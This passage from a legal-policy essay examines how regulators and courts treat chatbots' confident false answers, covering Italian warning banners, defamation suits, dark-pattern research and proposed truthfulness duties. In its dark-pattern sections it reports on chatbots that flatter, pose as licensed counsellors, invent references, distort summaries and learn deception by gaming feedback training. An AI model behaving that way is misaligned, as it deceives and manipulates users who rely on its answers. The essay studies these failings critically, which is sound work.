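DeepSeek had 120 days from receiving the December 2025 decision to report to the authority. Mistral had the same period after a decision in February 2026, and Scaleup had 90 days after one in April. All three reports should therefore have reached the authority by the end of the summer, but neither the authority nor the companies appear to have published any results. If a company breaks its commitments, the authority can reopen the case and impose a fine of between €10,000 and €10 million. It can also suspend a repeat offender's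 business for up to 30 days.

The commitments do not bind anyone else, but Cordone (2026) notes in *Transparency Of Information And Generative Artificial Intelligence* that other providers can still infer that the authority expects a warning that stays visible during use and appears in the user's own language. A general duty that covered ChatGPT and Gemini would need legislation or many more cases.

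### The dispute over the Digital Services Act

Because the conduct took place online, the competition authority had to ask Italy's communications regulator for its opinion. In all three cases, the regulator refused to give one and claimed that the subject was its own responsibility. It supervises compliance in Italy with the EU's Digital Services Act, which sets duties for online intermediaries such as platforms and search engines and bans them from deceiving or manipulating users.

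The communications regulator AGCOM argued in *Delibera N. 273/25/CONS* (2025) that DeepSeek works as a search engine because it can query the web, gather material from many sites and condense it into a single answer. It also relied on the preamble to the EU's AI Act, which gives a chatbot that searches the web as an example of how an AI system can provide an online search engine.

AGCM replied that DeepSeek searches the web only if the user switches that function on, and otherwise answers from what it learned in training. To illustrate the difference, its officials typed the Italian for "Hi, how are you?" into Google and DeepSeek. Google returned results about a song by the singer Dalida, while DeepSeek replied that it was well and asked how they were. The officials added that the Digital Services Act leaves consumer law in force. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that sector-specific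 rules override consumer law only where the two are incompatible. The communications regulator reserved the right to bring its own case and called for a new agreement on how it and AGCM should divide such work.

The classification affects a company's liability as well as which office handles a complaint. EU law gives search engines and hosting services some protection from liability for material that other people supply. If a chatbot company were classified as an intermediary, it would take on the Act's duties, but it might also claim that protection for its answers.

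### How a warning protects the company

A company can also use its warnings to users as evidence in court. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT falsely replied that the suit accused the radio host Mark Walters of fraud and embezzlement. Walters sued for defamation in Georgia, and in May 2025 the court in *Walters v. OpenAI* ruled for OpenAI without a trial. According to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025), the first ground was how a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have understood the answer. The law firm Benesch reads the decision as holding that the answer had no defamatory meaning because OpenAI had explicitly warned users about inaccuracies.

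But Riehl was an unusually sceptical reader. He sat on the foundation's board, knew that chatbots hallucinate, had seen several of OpenAI's warnings and found the answer suspicious, according to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog. He also admitted that he had not believed the answer, and Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) lists both this and the warnings as reasons for the result. Even Gibson Dunn, which represented OpenAI, credits the "red flags" in Riehl's conversation as well as the warnings. OpenAI would have a harder case if the reader had seen only a one-line warning under the chat box and believed the answer. The judge also found no negligence or actual malice by OpenAI, as ABA Journal reports, so the warnings were only part of its defence.

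Google made a similar argument in Delaware, where the activist Robby Starbuck is suing over 22 outputs from 2025, many of which contained invented accusations of serious crimes. Google asked the court to dismiss the case, partly on the ground that it warns users about accuracy. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), decided in July, the Delaware Superior Court refused because it did not yet know what the warning said, how prominent it was, or whether the people who read the false claims had seen it. Delaware law also does not require proof that a reader believed a defamatory statement, so doubts like Riehl's might not protect a company there.

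Starbuck says he told Google's legal department about false outputs before the 22 outputs in his lawsuit appeared. A general warning may count for less once a company knows about a particular error. But the ruling is preliminary, and Google can rely on its warnings again when the court has evidence about them.

In May 2026, a regional court in Munich went further against Google, ordering it to stop making false claims about two related publishers. The publishers had complained about an AI Overview that linked them to subscription scams after the system confused them with other companies. LG München I (2026) treated the overview as Google's own content and held that the protections for search engines did not apply. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) reports that the overview began "Yes, [company] is known for dubious business practices", followed by a list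 of warning signs and tips for users. The court cited that confident opening and structure as evidence that Google was speaking in its own words.

Google had argued that users could check the search results, but the court did not accept that checking was their responsibility. Warning users to check the answers relies on much the same argument, although the court did not base its decision on a warning label. Google has said it will appeal, and the law firm SKW Schwarz contrasts the judgment with another German decision, so the law in Germany is unsettled.

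In all these cases, the false answer was about the plaintiff. A user who acts on a wrong answer may have a weaker claim, because the company can reply that it told the user to check.

When the Italian case opened, DeepSeek's terms of use placed responsibility for any judgement based on an answer on "you alone", a passage that AGCM quoted in its charge. AGCM objected that users would struggle to find and read the terms, and DeepSeek's new banner links to an Italian translation. If the clause is still there, AGCM has made it easier for DeepSeek to argue that users accepted the risk. An Italian court might refuse to enforce such a clause against a consumer. A legislature that required warnings could settle the matter by stating that they do not reduce a company's liability.

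### A cautious line under a confident answer

If ChatGPT's answer about the Isa had appeared above DeepSeek's new banner, the saver would have read detailed advice on investing £25,000, followed by a warning that answers may contain inaccuracies. That warning is too general to give the saver a reason to suspect the £25,000 figure in particular. It also appears under every correct answer, and someone who has used a chatbot for months without noticing a mistake will probably stop reading it. The notice also resembles the kind of fine print that does not cure a deceptive claim under American law.

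The Italian authority, AGCM, would probably reply that its warnings serve a different purpose. It accepted them as a way to let consumers decide whether, when and how to use a chatbot, and a general fact about the product is useful for that decision. It could add that the banner, unlike fine print, stays on the screen in the user's own language, and that DeepSeek's extra line puts a reminder where mistakes do the most harm. A company also could not put the warning only on wrong answers, because if it knew which answers were wrong, it would correct them.

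That reply is persuasive about the choice of chatbot but weaker on the decisions people make after reading an answer, which were also part of the authority's charge. None of the Italian warnings includes a company's own test results on the kinds of question its chatbot often gets wrong. Even DeepSeek's extra line is the same for a routine medical question as for one the model usually gets wrong. A warning with an error rate for the type of question would be more useful, but it would also be more expensive, because the company would have to measure that rate and keep it up to date.

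## The view that false certainty should be banned as manipulative design

A warning beside the chat box does not change the answer. People who want to regulate the answer itself often borrow the idea of a dark pattern, a design that tricks or pressures users into choices they would not otherwise make. The classic example is a fake countdown timer. A shop's website says a discount ends in ten minutes, the shopper hurries to pay, and the timer restarts for the next visitor. The obvious remedy is to make the shop remove the timer rather than add a notice that offers may last longer than shown.

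In September 2022 FTC staff published *Bringing Dark Patterns to Light*, which sorted dark patterns into four categories: designs that create false beliefs, hide or delay important information, lead to unauthorised charges, or obscure or undermine privacy choices. A fake countdown timer creates a false belief. A wrong answer stated without qualification arguably does too, and omitting a caveat resembles hiding information. But the report created no new offence. The FTC must still prove deception or unfairness under Section 5 to act against a dark pattern, so the label alone adds little in federal law. A ban on false certainty would need a new rule, and the case for one depends on how closely a chatbot's tone resembles the fake timer.

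The shop controls its countdown timer, and a chatbot company controls much of how its chatbot sounds. Both exploit mental shortcuts. People hurry when something seems scarce, and they trust a confident answer because they take confidence as a sign of knowledge. Trusting confidence is sensible with a pharmacist, who will usually hesitate when unsure, but a chatbot can sound just as sure when it is guessing. The shop gains a sale, and the chatbot company gains a user who trusts the product enough to come back or subscribe.

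Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) present much of this argument in *The Siren Song of LLMs*. They write that training for confident, fluent delivery can encourage "authoritative hallucinations", and they favour prohibiting manipulative techniques and setting design standards against fake authority.

### What researchers count as a dark pattern

In May 2026, the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties nonprofit in Washington, published *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026). Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria started with dark patterns from earlier research on websites, games and other interfaces, and kept those that could occur in a chatbot. The resulting 37 patterns include chatbots promising to keep a secret and chatbots making users feel guilty for leaving.

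"Hallucinations" is one of the 37. Joshi and colleagues define it as fictional or inaccurate information that a chatbot confidently presents as ground truth, such as faulty medical advice. They accept that a hallucination may be a technical problem rather than a choice. They are largely concerned with how it is delivered, because false or uncertain information can seriously mislead people when it sounds authoritative or persuasive. They also say that companies often build chatbot interfaces to feel seamless and authoritative, which makes users less likely to question what they read.

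Another of the patterns, "selective framing", can occur even when every statement in an answer is true. The chatbot emphasises some information, plays down or omits the rest, and may imply that the question has a single simple answer. For example, an answer that recommends one treatment for back pain without mentioning that doctors disagree overstates how settled the matter is. Joshi and colleagues concede that a chatbot cannot present every perspective on every question, and they ask companies only to pay more attention to framing that could do social harm or increase bias.

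The catalogue establishes that confident falsehood is a "dark pattern" as designers use the term, which is more broadly than lawyers do. It does not measure how often the patterns occur or how much they affect people. Joshi and colleagues make recommendations about privacy, autonomy, emotional manipulation and financial harm, but none about how certain an answer should sound. They cite Shi and colleagues for the danger of authoritative delivery, but Shi and colleagues took the point from earlier research, so the two works are not independent evidence for it.

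Shi and colleagues tested whether people notice manipulation. They interviewed 34 regular chatbot users, all under 30, and showed each one 11 short scenarios. Every scenario paired a reply containing a dark pattern with a neutral reply to the same request. The interviewer then asked whether anything in either reply felt manipulative or deceptive.

No scenario was specifically about false certainty. The closest was "simulated authority", in which a chatbot adopts the tone of a doctor, lawyer or adviser without the expertise, so that users may mistake confidence for credibility. Of the 34 participants, 29 noticed it. But the chatbot in that scenario also posed as a licensed mental health counsellor and gave a licence number, so participants may have been reacting more to the false licence than to the tone. In another scenario the chatbot invented academic references, and one participant said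 the model was "making things up to look authoritative".

Participants found gentler patterns harder to spot. Only half noticed excessive flattery, and 19 of 34 noticed needlessly long answers. Shi and colleagues report an overall recognition rate of 82.9%, but that figure is doubtful because they also report that the average participant recognised about 7.5 of the 11 patterns, or 68%. People would probably notice less in ordinary use, where nobody shows them a neutral answer for comparison or asks about manipulation. The study also does not show whether an assured tone changes what people believe or do.

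Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, tested the chatbots themselves. They wrote 660 prompts, with help from AI models, to draw out six patterns:

- favouring the developer's own products
- fostering a false friendship to keep the user
- sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear at the expense of honesty
- posing as a person
- producing harmful content
- "sneaking", or changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it

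They gave these prompts to 14 models and had three of those models judge all the replies. On average, the judges found the pattern in 48% of conversations. Sneaking was the most common, at 79%, and sycophancy was the least common, at 13%.

Kran and colleagues did not include false certainty among their six categories, which they derived mainly from the incentives of a subscription business, and they do not claim the list is complete. Adding it would require a different kind of test. A judge can see from a single conversation that a chatbot has praised its maker's products, but to tell whether an unhedged answer is overconfident, the judge has to know whether the answer is right, and preferably how often the system is right about such questions.

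The tested models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are out of date, but the differences between developers still matter to the analogy. Average rates ranged from 30% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B, and models from the same company tended to have similar rates. This supports the claim that companies can influence how manipulative their chatbots are. However, the prompts were deliberately provocative, and Kran and colleagues could not test the private system prompts that companies use in their products.

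### Broad rules on interfaces

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms to design, organise or operate their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. A misleadingly confident answer could fit that description, but Article 25 mostly does not apply to chatbots.

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, which bans manipulative design, binds only online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, which store users' material and share it with the public. A chatbot's answer normally goes to one person. Italy's communications regulator says DeepSeek works as a search engine, but search engines are not online platforms either. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 25 also excludes practices already covered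 by the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or data protection law. It therefore doesn't apply to most misleading conduct by businesses towards consumers, whatever kind of service they run.

California's Consumer Privacy Act defines a dark pattern as a user interface with the "substantial effect of subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice". Under the state's privacy regulations, a company's intent is relevant but not decisive. If a company learns that its interface unintentionally impairs people's choices and leaves it unchanged, the interface may count as a dark pattern.

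A company that knows its chatbot sounds equally sure of good and bad tax advice is in a similar position. But the act uses its definition of a dark pattern to decide whether people have validly agreed to the use of their personal data, and agreement obtained through a dark pattern does not count as consent. Someone who follows a wrong answer about tax has not agreed to anything, so the act offers no remedy, even if its definition describes the problem well.

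On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a much wider rule in its Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, Article 10 of the proposal closely follows the wording of Article 25 but covers every trader with an online interface. It would ban interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise to materially distort their economic behaviour. Chatbot companies that deal with consumers would clearly count as traders.

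The proposal would also remove an obstacle to cases about free chatbots. It expressly makes continuing to use a service a transactional decision, which until now has been a matter of interpretation (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*). In large cross-border cases, the Commission itself could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

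As of early December 2026, none of this is law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have yet to take positions and may change the text. The rules would apply to companies 12 months after the act enters into force.

It is also unclear whether Article 10 would cover the tone of an answer. Public discussion has focused on familiar tricks, such as false claims that a product is almost sold out, an example in The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026). A chatbot company could argue that its interface is the chat box, menus and buttons, and that the answers are content passing through it. A regulator would reply that in a chatbot the conversation is the interface. The Digital Services Act's definition of an online interface as any software, including websites and apps, supports the regulator,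 but the argument is untested.

The Commission could later try to settle the matter by adding false certainty to the act's blacklist of designs that are unfair in all circumstances. Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) reported ten such designs in a draft that leaked two days before publication. Article 10 would allow the Commission to extend the list without a new act of the legislature. Sibony and colleagues welcome this power, while EU Internet Law & Policy Blog expects questions about whether the Commission may create outright bans in this way. An entry for "false certainty" would be harder to write than one for fake timers, because every entry must describe a design that is never acceptable, and confident answers are usually acceptable.

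In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser to the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes the new prohibitions but argues that the proposal still leaves users to do too much to protect themselves. Supporters of a ban on false certainty make the same complaint about warnings, which leave users to find the mistakes.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

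The EU's AI Act already bans some manipulation by AI systems, including chatbots. A company that breaks the ban, in Article 5(1)(a), risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In guidelines on the ban published in February 2025, the European Commission advised authorities to interpret it narrowly because the penalties are so high. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

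The ban applies only if four conditions are met. The first is that someone has placed an AI system on the EU market, put it into service or used it, which is true of any chatbot offered there.

The system must also deploy a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. A confident tone is not subliminal, since users can read every word. It could be purposefully manipulative, a term the Commission applies to techniques that aim to influence people in ways that undermine their free choice, typically by exploiting cognitive biases. A technique can meet this description even if no human intended the manipulation. The Commission gives the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques because they "game" training on human feedback. Chatbots are usually thought to avoid hedging for a similar reason. But manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental" does not count if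 the company has taken appropriate steps to prevent any significant harm that is reasonably likely.

A confident wrong answer fits better under the third kind of technique, deception. The Commission describes deceptive techniques as presenting false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people and influencing their behaviour in ways that undermine their autonomy. Here too, a system may have learned to deceive without anyone wanting it to. On its own, the Commission's description would cover many hallucinations.

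The Commission then allows that a generative AI system that "incidentally presents false or misleading information and hallucinates" may fall outside the definition of deceptive techniques, given what the technology can currently do. This exception applies in particular where a company has properly informed users of the system's limits and built in safeguards to minimise such errors. The system must also not be intended for or deployed in sensitive areas where serious harm is likely, such as health, education or elections.

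This passage gives a chatbot company a good but incomplete defence. The word "may" allows for exceptions, and people constantly ask general-purpose chatbots about their health. The company could say that it never intended the chatbot for medical use, but that would be less convincing if the chatbot readily recommended doses. The passage also refers to safeguards, which regulators could examine. A company would struggle to show that it had kept misleading answers to a minimum if it had tested a way to make its chatbot admit doubt, found that it worked and left it out to keep users happy.

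The reference to informing users is less helpful to supporters of a ban, because it gives warnings another legal use. A standing notice that the chatbot makes mistakes helps the company show that its hallucinations are not deceptive techniques, even if few users read it. The Commission accepts in a footnote that chatbots and deepfakes can sometimes distort people's behaviour despite information notices, but it is discussing the AI Act's duties to disclose that people are dealing with AI, not notices about accuracy.

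The next condition is that the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour. It must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. An authority need only show that this is reasonably likely, not that it has already happened, but it needs a plausible causal link between the technique and the decision. Suppose a saver in Dublin pays too much into a pension because a chatbot stated the wrong limit without hedging. The false figure contributed to the mistake, but if the saver would have relied just as readily on "I think the limit is...", the confident tone made no difference. To attribute the decision to the tone, the authority would have to compare how people act on the same wrong answer with and without a hedge.

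Finally, the distorted behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The Commission includes physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and tells authorities to consider how severe, widespread and lasting the harm is and how vulnerable the victims are. A wrong dose for a child could easily qualify, but an excess pension payment that the saver can reclaim probably would not. The Commission considers the number of people affected but also expects the effect on each individual to be material and significant, so small harms to a million people might not be enough.

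Together, the conditions limit Article 5(1)(a) to severe cases. It might well cover a chatbot that confidently urged people to stop taking their medicine. It does not cover ordinary overconfident answers, so a legislature that wanted to ban them would have to remove or lower the threshold of harm.

### Bans on particular cues

California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, avoids most of these difficulties by targeting only implied health credentials. State law already barred unlicensed people from using titles, letters or phrases that imply a licence to practise a health profession. AB 489 extends those bans to developers and deployers of AI systems that use such terms in their advertising or functions. It also prohibits wording that implies a licensed human is providing the advice. Health licensing boards enforce the law, and each use of a prohibited term is a separate violation.

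A board can enforce this rule by reading the chatbot's output. If the chatbot calls itself a licensed counsellor, the board doesn't have to establish whether its advice was sound, what the user believed, who was harmed or whether the company intended the claim. A company can also comply without much guesswork by testing whether its chatbot ever claims a licence and training it not to.

But a chatbot that never mentions a licence can flatly state a wrong dose without breaching AB 489. The law also targets a cue that people seem comparatively good at spotting. It forbids chatbots like the counsellor with the invented licence number in Shi and colleagues' study, which made most participants suspicious, whereas a plain declarative sentence contains no such cue. However, a desperate person at home may be less alert than an interview participant, and one participant who noticed the false licence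 pointed out that the advice could harm someone who followed it.

Legislators could extend the method to other cues that make a chatbot seem more reliable than it is, such as invented references, false statements that it has checked a source, and claims that it never hallucinates, which Joshi and colleagues list under another pattern, "misrepresenting". Each is a specific false statement that an enforcer could check. None of these bans would have changed the answer about the £25,000 Isa allowance, which, as far as Which? reported, gave a wrong figure with no sign of doubt but contained no false credentials.

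### Where the comparison with a timer breaks down

A fake timer pushes shoppers to buy, and the shop profits when they do. An unhedged answer about Isas doesn't push the saver to buy anything, and OpenAI earns nothing extra if the saver pays in £25,000 instead of £20,000. OpenAI does gain from the user's trust, but only indirectly. Joshi and colleagues themselves observe that legal definitions of dark patterns focus on practices that induce people to hand over something of value, such as money or data, while design research also includes psychological and cumulative harms.

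This objection is weaker than it looks. Researchers have long distinguished dark patterns that change people's options from those that change their information, and the second kind, such as hiding a fee until the last page, doesn't require a button. In shopping, a chatbot's false certainty can also lead straight to a sale. Joshi and colleagues cite research in which preference training encouraged models to recommend products more positively than their own internal assessments supported. If the company also earns a commission or sells advertising, false certainty closely resembles the timer. The resemblance is much weaker for questions about history or a child's rash, so a ban based on the comparison with dark patterns would be easiest to defend if it started with shopping.

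Intent is a more serious problem. Someone wrote the code that restarts the timer, and knew that the offer would not end. Some definitions of dark patterns depend on such knowledge. Shi and colleagues quote an earlier one by Luguri and Strahilevitz, which refers to interfaces whose designers "knowingly confuse users". But no one at OpenAI knew that a particular answer about Isas would be wrong. Even the participants in Shi and colleagues' study, who had just read the manipulative replies, disagreed about who was responsible. For the false counsellor, 22 blamed the company and eight blamed the model. For the invented references, 11 blamed the company and 13 blamed the model.

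Supporters of a ban reply that a design duty can be based on effects. The AI Act covers techniques with the "objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour, and California's definition also refers to effects. The Commission gives the example of a wellbeing chatbot that is meant to help people live healthily but encourages some of them to exercise dangerously. The Act's ban would cover the chatbot, whatever the company intended, if users could be expected to follow the advice and come to serious harm, and the company took no appropriate steps to prevent it. Joshi and colleagues define dark patterns from the user's point of view. They argue that differences between platforms point to the companies' design choices, even where nobody chose a particular reply.

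Judging designs by their effects removes the need to find a culprit, but it does not address the fact that many users like confident answers. No shopper wants a fake timer, whereas most people asking for a capital city or a bus route want a plain reply. In Shi and colleagues' study, participants preferred the manipulative version in 57 of the 310 cases in which they were counted as having recognised it. One participant, shown a chatbot's flattering guess at a user's IQ, did not entirely believe the number but preferred it to a cautious reply because they "needed an exact number rather than a vague answer". A ban would stop users from knowingly choosing false precision in this way, and its defenders would have to justify that, perhaps by pointing to the people who cannot tell that the number is invented.

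A confident tone is also false less often than a timer that restarts for every visitor. The timer misleads everyone who believes it, while the tone misleads only when the system had no good reason to be sure, and for easy questions a good chatbot usually has one. A regulator can therefore order a shop to remove the timer without losing anything of value, but an order to remove confidence would make many good answers worse to improve a smaller number of bad ones. Joshi and colleagues allow for such mixed designs. They separate patterns that users may want, given the right guardrails, from those that companies should avoid entirely, such as exploiting people when they are vulnerable, and they do not name hallucinations in the second group.

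A duty based on effects can accommodate this if it applies to the company's conduct across many answers. The company would have to test where its chatbot's confident wording leads people to accept wrong answers, and then take reasonable steps, such as having it express doubt about those kinds of question or decline to answer them. The Commission already expects something similar under the AI Act, listing safe design, technical safeguards, transparency and user control as measures a chatbot's provider should take before release. OpenAI would not breach such a duty through a single confident mistake about an Isa, but it would if it ignored test results showing that savers regularly acted on such mistakes.

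## The view that companies should owe a duty of truthfulness

Under a rule against false certainty, ChatGPT could still have given the saver the wrong Isa limit, as long as the answer admitted some doubt. Supporters of a duty of truthfulness want the law to govern what the answers say as well. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) make the fullest case for such a duty, mainly under EU law, in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*

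### Careless speech

Their name for the problem is careless speech, meaning speech that lacks appropriate care for truth. It is text that answers a factual question and that an average user would reasonably take to be true. An answer that makes factual claims with no sign of doubt will normally meet that test. It must also have at least one of seven defects:

- false or invented facts
- reliance on a single viewpoint or school of thought
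- missing context
- no sign of uncertainty where the system has little to go on
- no references
- references with no basis in the works they cite
- inaccurate summaries of the works they cite

An answer can be true and still count as careless speech if it fails to signal uncertainty. For example, a chatbot might correctly guess a stranger's birthday but state the date without saying it is a guess.

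Wachter and colleagues worry less about obvious hallucinations than about small errors. When they asked Microsoft's Bing why Boris Johnson was indicted, it returned a description of a political scandal, although the former prime minister had never been indicted. Anyone who follows British news would reject that answer. ChatGPT also gave users the false claim that EU data protection law requires explicit consent for processing personal data. Consent is one of several possible legal bases, but only someone who knows the law would notice the mistake.

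Errors like this seldom cause a loss that anyone could sue over, but the fear is that they accumulate as people copy them into web pages and developers train new models on those pages. Wachter and colleagues compare this with the Scots edition of Wikipedia, much of which an American teenager wrote by looking up English words one at a time in a dictionary. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to write in Scots in January 2024, it produced English in a comic Scottish accent.

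These examples illustrate the harm but don't measure it. The experiments they cite on models that deteriorate when trained on AI output mostly involved images, and they accept that the harms of careless speech are hard to quantify. This is awkward for a proposed law because a legislature would have to weigh known costs to companies against a harm of unknown size.

### The few duties that already exist

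Wachter and colleagues found no general duty to tell the truth in EU law. Freedom of expression protects incorrect statements unless they infringe other people's rights. Human rights law mostly binds states, so a user could rarely rely on it directly against OpenAI.

Narrower duties apply to particular occupations and institutions. Advertisers must not mislead consumers, and journalists must try in good faith to be accurate. A non-binding UNESCO recommendation asks researchers to report honestly and, when they speak outside their field, not to mislead the public about their expertise. Many European countries require archives and libraries to keep accurate records. Wachter and colleagues find the duty on archives and libraries the most promising model among those linked to free expression, because people increasingly use chatbots to look things up. The comparison is limited, though, because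 a library is responsible for its catalogue and not for the truth of every book it holds.

The AI Act doesn't fill the gap. It requires companies to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot, but knowing this doesn't help them judge whether a particular answer is true.

### The German autocomplete case

The most promising route to a duty of truthfulness that Wachter and colleagues found relies on a dispute about Google's autocomplete. In 2010 the founder of a German company typed his own name into Google, and autocomplete suggested adding "Scientology" and "Betrug", the German word for fraud. He said he had no connection with either, and sued.

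Two courts in Cologne dismissed the claim, holding that users would understand the suggestions only as a sign of what other people had searched for or what appeared on linked pages. Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the BGH, overturned that decision in *Google "Autocomplete"* (2013). It reasoned that Google designs the feature to be helpful, so users expect a real connection between the name and the suggested word, or at least think one possible. It also held that the suggestions were Google's own content because its program had produced them, so the company could not rely on the legal protection for other people's material.

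Wachter and colleagues argue that the same reasoning could apply to chatbots, which developers also tune to be helpful. If so, a company could not defend a false answer merely by saying that its model predicts words. It also weakens Mistral's argument to the Italian authority that everyone knows AI systems hallucinate, because people can know how a system works and still expect its answers to be true.

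The ruling gives less support to a general duty than the paper's abstract suggests by saying that the court held Google liable for defamation. The BGH held Google responsible only once it knew of a violation, and Google then had to prevent similar ones. It did not have to check suggestions in advance. *Google Obliged to Delete “Autocomplete” Entries* (Raab, 2014) reports that the BGH sent the case back to Cologne, where the court barred the "Scientology" suggestion because Google had refused a request to remove it. The claim over "fraud" failed because Google had removed that suggestion quickly, and the founder received no compensation.

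Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that the ruling creates no duty to be accurate from the start and that it protected a person's reputation, which careless speech seldom damages. Both limits would matter to the saver with the Isa, because the wrong figure does not concern the saver's character and the saver cannot report an unnoticed error. The Munich court that ruled on AI Overviews in 2026 also treated the text as Google's own content, but that case too concerned damaging claims about named businesses.

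### Accuracy, care and honest certainty

Wachter and colleagues therefore propose a new legal duty to minimise careless speech. It would apply to companies that provide general-purpose models and to those that sell specialised products built on them. These companies would have to align their systems with "ground truth", draw on a range of sources and not just the most frequent statements, and report publicly on how they do this. On contentious topics they would have to consult the people affected, and the public would have a say in how companies adjust their models.

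The paper mentions "measures and indicators of uncertainty" as one way a company might comply with the duty. The University of Oxford's press release about the paper, *Large Language Models pose a risk to society and need tighter regulation*, goes further, listing "confidence scoring functions" among the things the duty would mean. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin complains that the researchers are unclear about exactly what the duty would require. The criticism is fair, partly because "a duty to tell the truth" can mean a duty to be accurate, to take reasonable care, or to signal certainty honestly.

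Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 tax questions and gets 900 right. Under a duty of accuracy, the company has broken the law 100 times, however hard it tried. Under a duty of reasonable care, it has broken the law only if it skipped tests or corrections that a sensible developer would have carried out, so it may not be liable for any of the errors.

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers and 100 are wrong. Whether the company has met a duty to signal certainty honestly depends on how certain the chatbot sounded in each answer. If it stated all 1,000 flatly, it showed more certainty than its record justified. If it marked 200 as doubtful and those included 90 of the errors, the company would have a good defence, because only ten of the 800 flat answers were wrong.

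Honest signalling demands the least because the company only has to know roughly how often its system is right about questions of that kind, not the right answer itself. A company with a weak model can comply as well as one with a strong model by having it express more doubt. This duty also applies most directly to how answers are presented. By contrast, OpenAI could satisfy a duty of accuracy by correcting the Isa figure and leaving the confident wording around it unchanged.

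Even a duty to signal confidence honestly would be very demanding if the law required every answer to express the right amount of doubt, which no known method can ensure. A workable duty would require companies to take reasonable care over how certain their answers sound, and would judge each company on many answers together. It would therefore depend on whether a regulator can test calibration, meaning how closely the certainty expressed in answers matches how often they are correct.

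Wachter and colleagues overstate the case when they write that language models have no internal conception of confidence. GPT-4's internal probabilities were well calibrated after pretraining, and Kalai and colleagues caught errors in later models by asking them each question twice. If a system already contains usable signs of doubt, a company has less excuse for hiding them from users.

### What doctors, lawyers and financial advisers owe

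The law does not generally require professionals to be right. In England, a doctor who makes a wrong diagnosis is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have accepted the same approach. But since the UK Supreme Court's decision in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about a treatment's material risks and any reasonable alternatives. A doctor can therefore breach this duty by confidently recommending a sound treatment without mentioning a serious risk.

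American lawyers work under similar expectations. The American Bar Association's model rules, which states adopt with variations, require lawyers to be competent, give "candid advice", and explain matters well enough for clients to make informed decisions. A lawyer who tells a client that a case is uncertain does not break these rules by losing it.

EU law requires investment firms to give clients information that is "fair, clear and not misleading" and to recommend only suitable products. A firm that forecasts an investment's performance must add a prominent warning that forecasts are not a reliable guide to the future. This rule directly governs how certain a statement appears, but a fixed warning has the same weakness as the banners in Italy.

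In each profession, the law requires both care and candour about risks or limits. Wachter and colleagues think such duties would transfer most easily to specialised products, since a chatbot that assesses patients does much the same job as a clinician. They place general medical chatbots between a health website and a doctor, because these chatbots draw on general sources but give direct, personal and convincing advice. They also point out that software engineers and data scientists have no professional standards comparable to those in medicine or law.

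A company could reply that professionals owe more because they take on particular clients, question them and usually charge a fee, while a chatbot may have only one line of context from someone who pays nothing. This is a good reason not to hold OpenAI to a doctor's standard of skill, but a weaker reason to allow chatbot answers that conceal guesswork, since disclosing uncertainty doesn't require examining the user as a doctor would.

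### What the US government asks of the AI it buys

A rule about admitting uncertainty already exists for AI systems that US federal agencies buy. President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), requires agencies to buy only language models developed under two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Under the first, models must answer factual questions truthfully and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory".

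The White House budget office (OMB) set out the details that December in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). New contracts must include both principles, and an agency can end a contract if the supplier refuses to correct a violation. For some uses, agencies may ask for the system prompts that govern how a model responds when reliable information is incomplete, or for test scores comparing its honesty and accuracy on ambiguous questions with those on straightforward ones. The memo expires after two years unless OMB extends it. In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) told its contracting officers to add a clause on the principles to new AI contracts, except its management and operating contracts.

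None of this gives consumers any rights. According to the Federal Register text, the government should be slow to regulate how privately sold AI models work, and the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States. A company may offer the public a model that doesn't indicate uncertainty, even if the one it sells the government does.

The wording would also fail to cover many overconfident answers. It requires answers to express doubt where the available information is incomplete or contradictory. Reliable information about the Isa limit was complete and consistent, but ChatGPT still missed the error. Wachter and colleagues' definition covers more because it also calls for signs of uncertainty when a system has processed few relevant sources or gives different answers to the same question over time.

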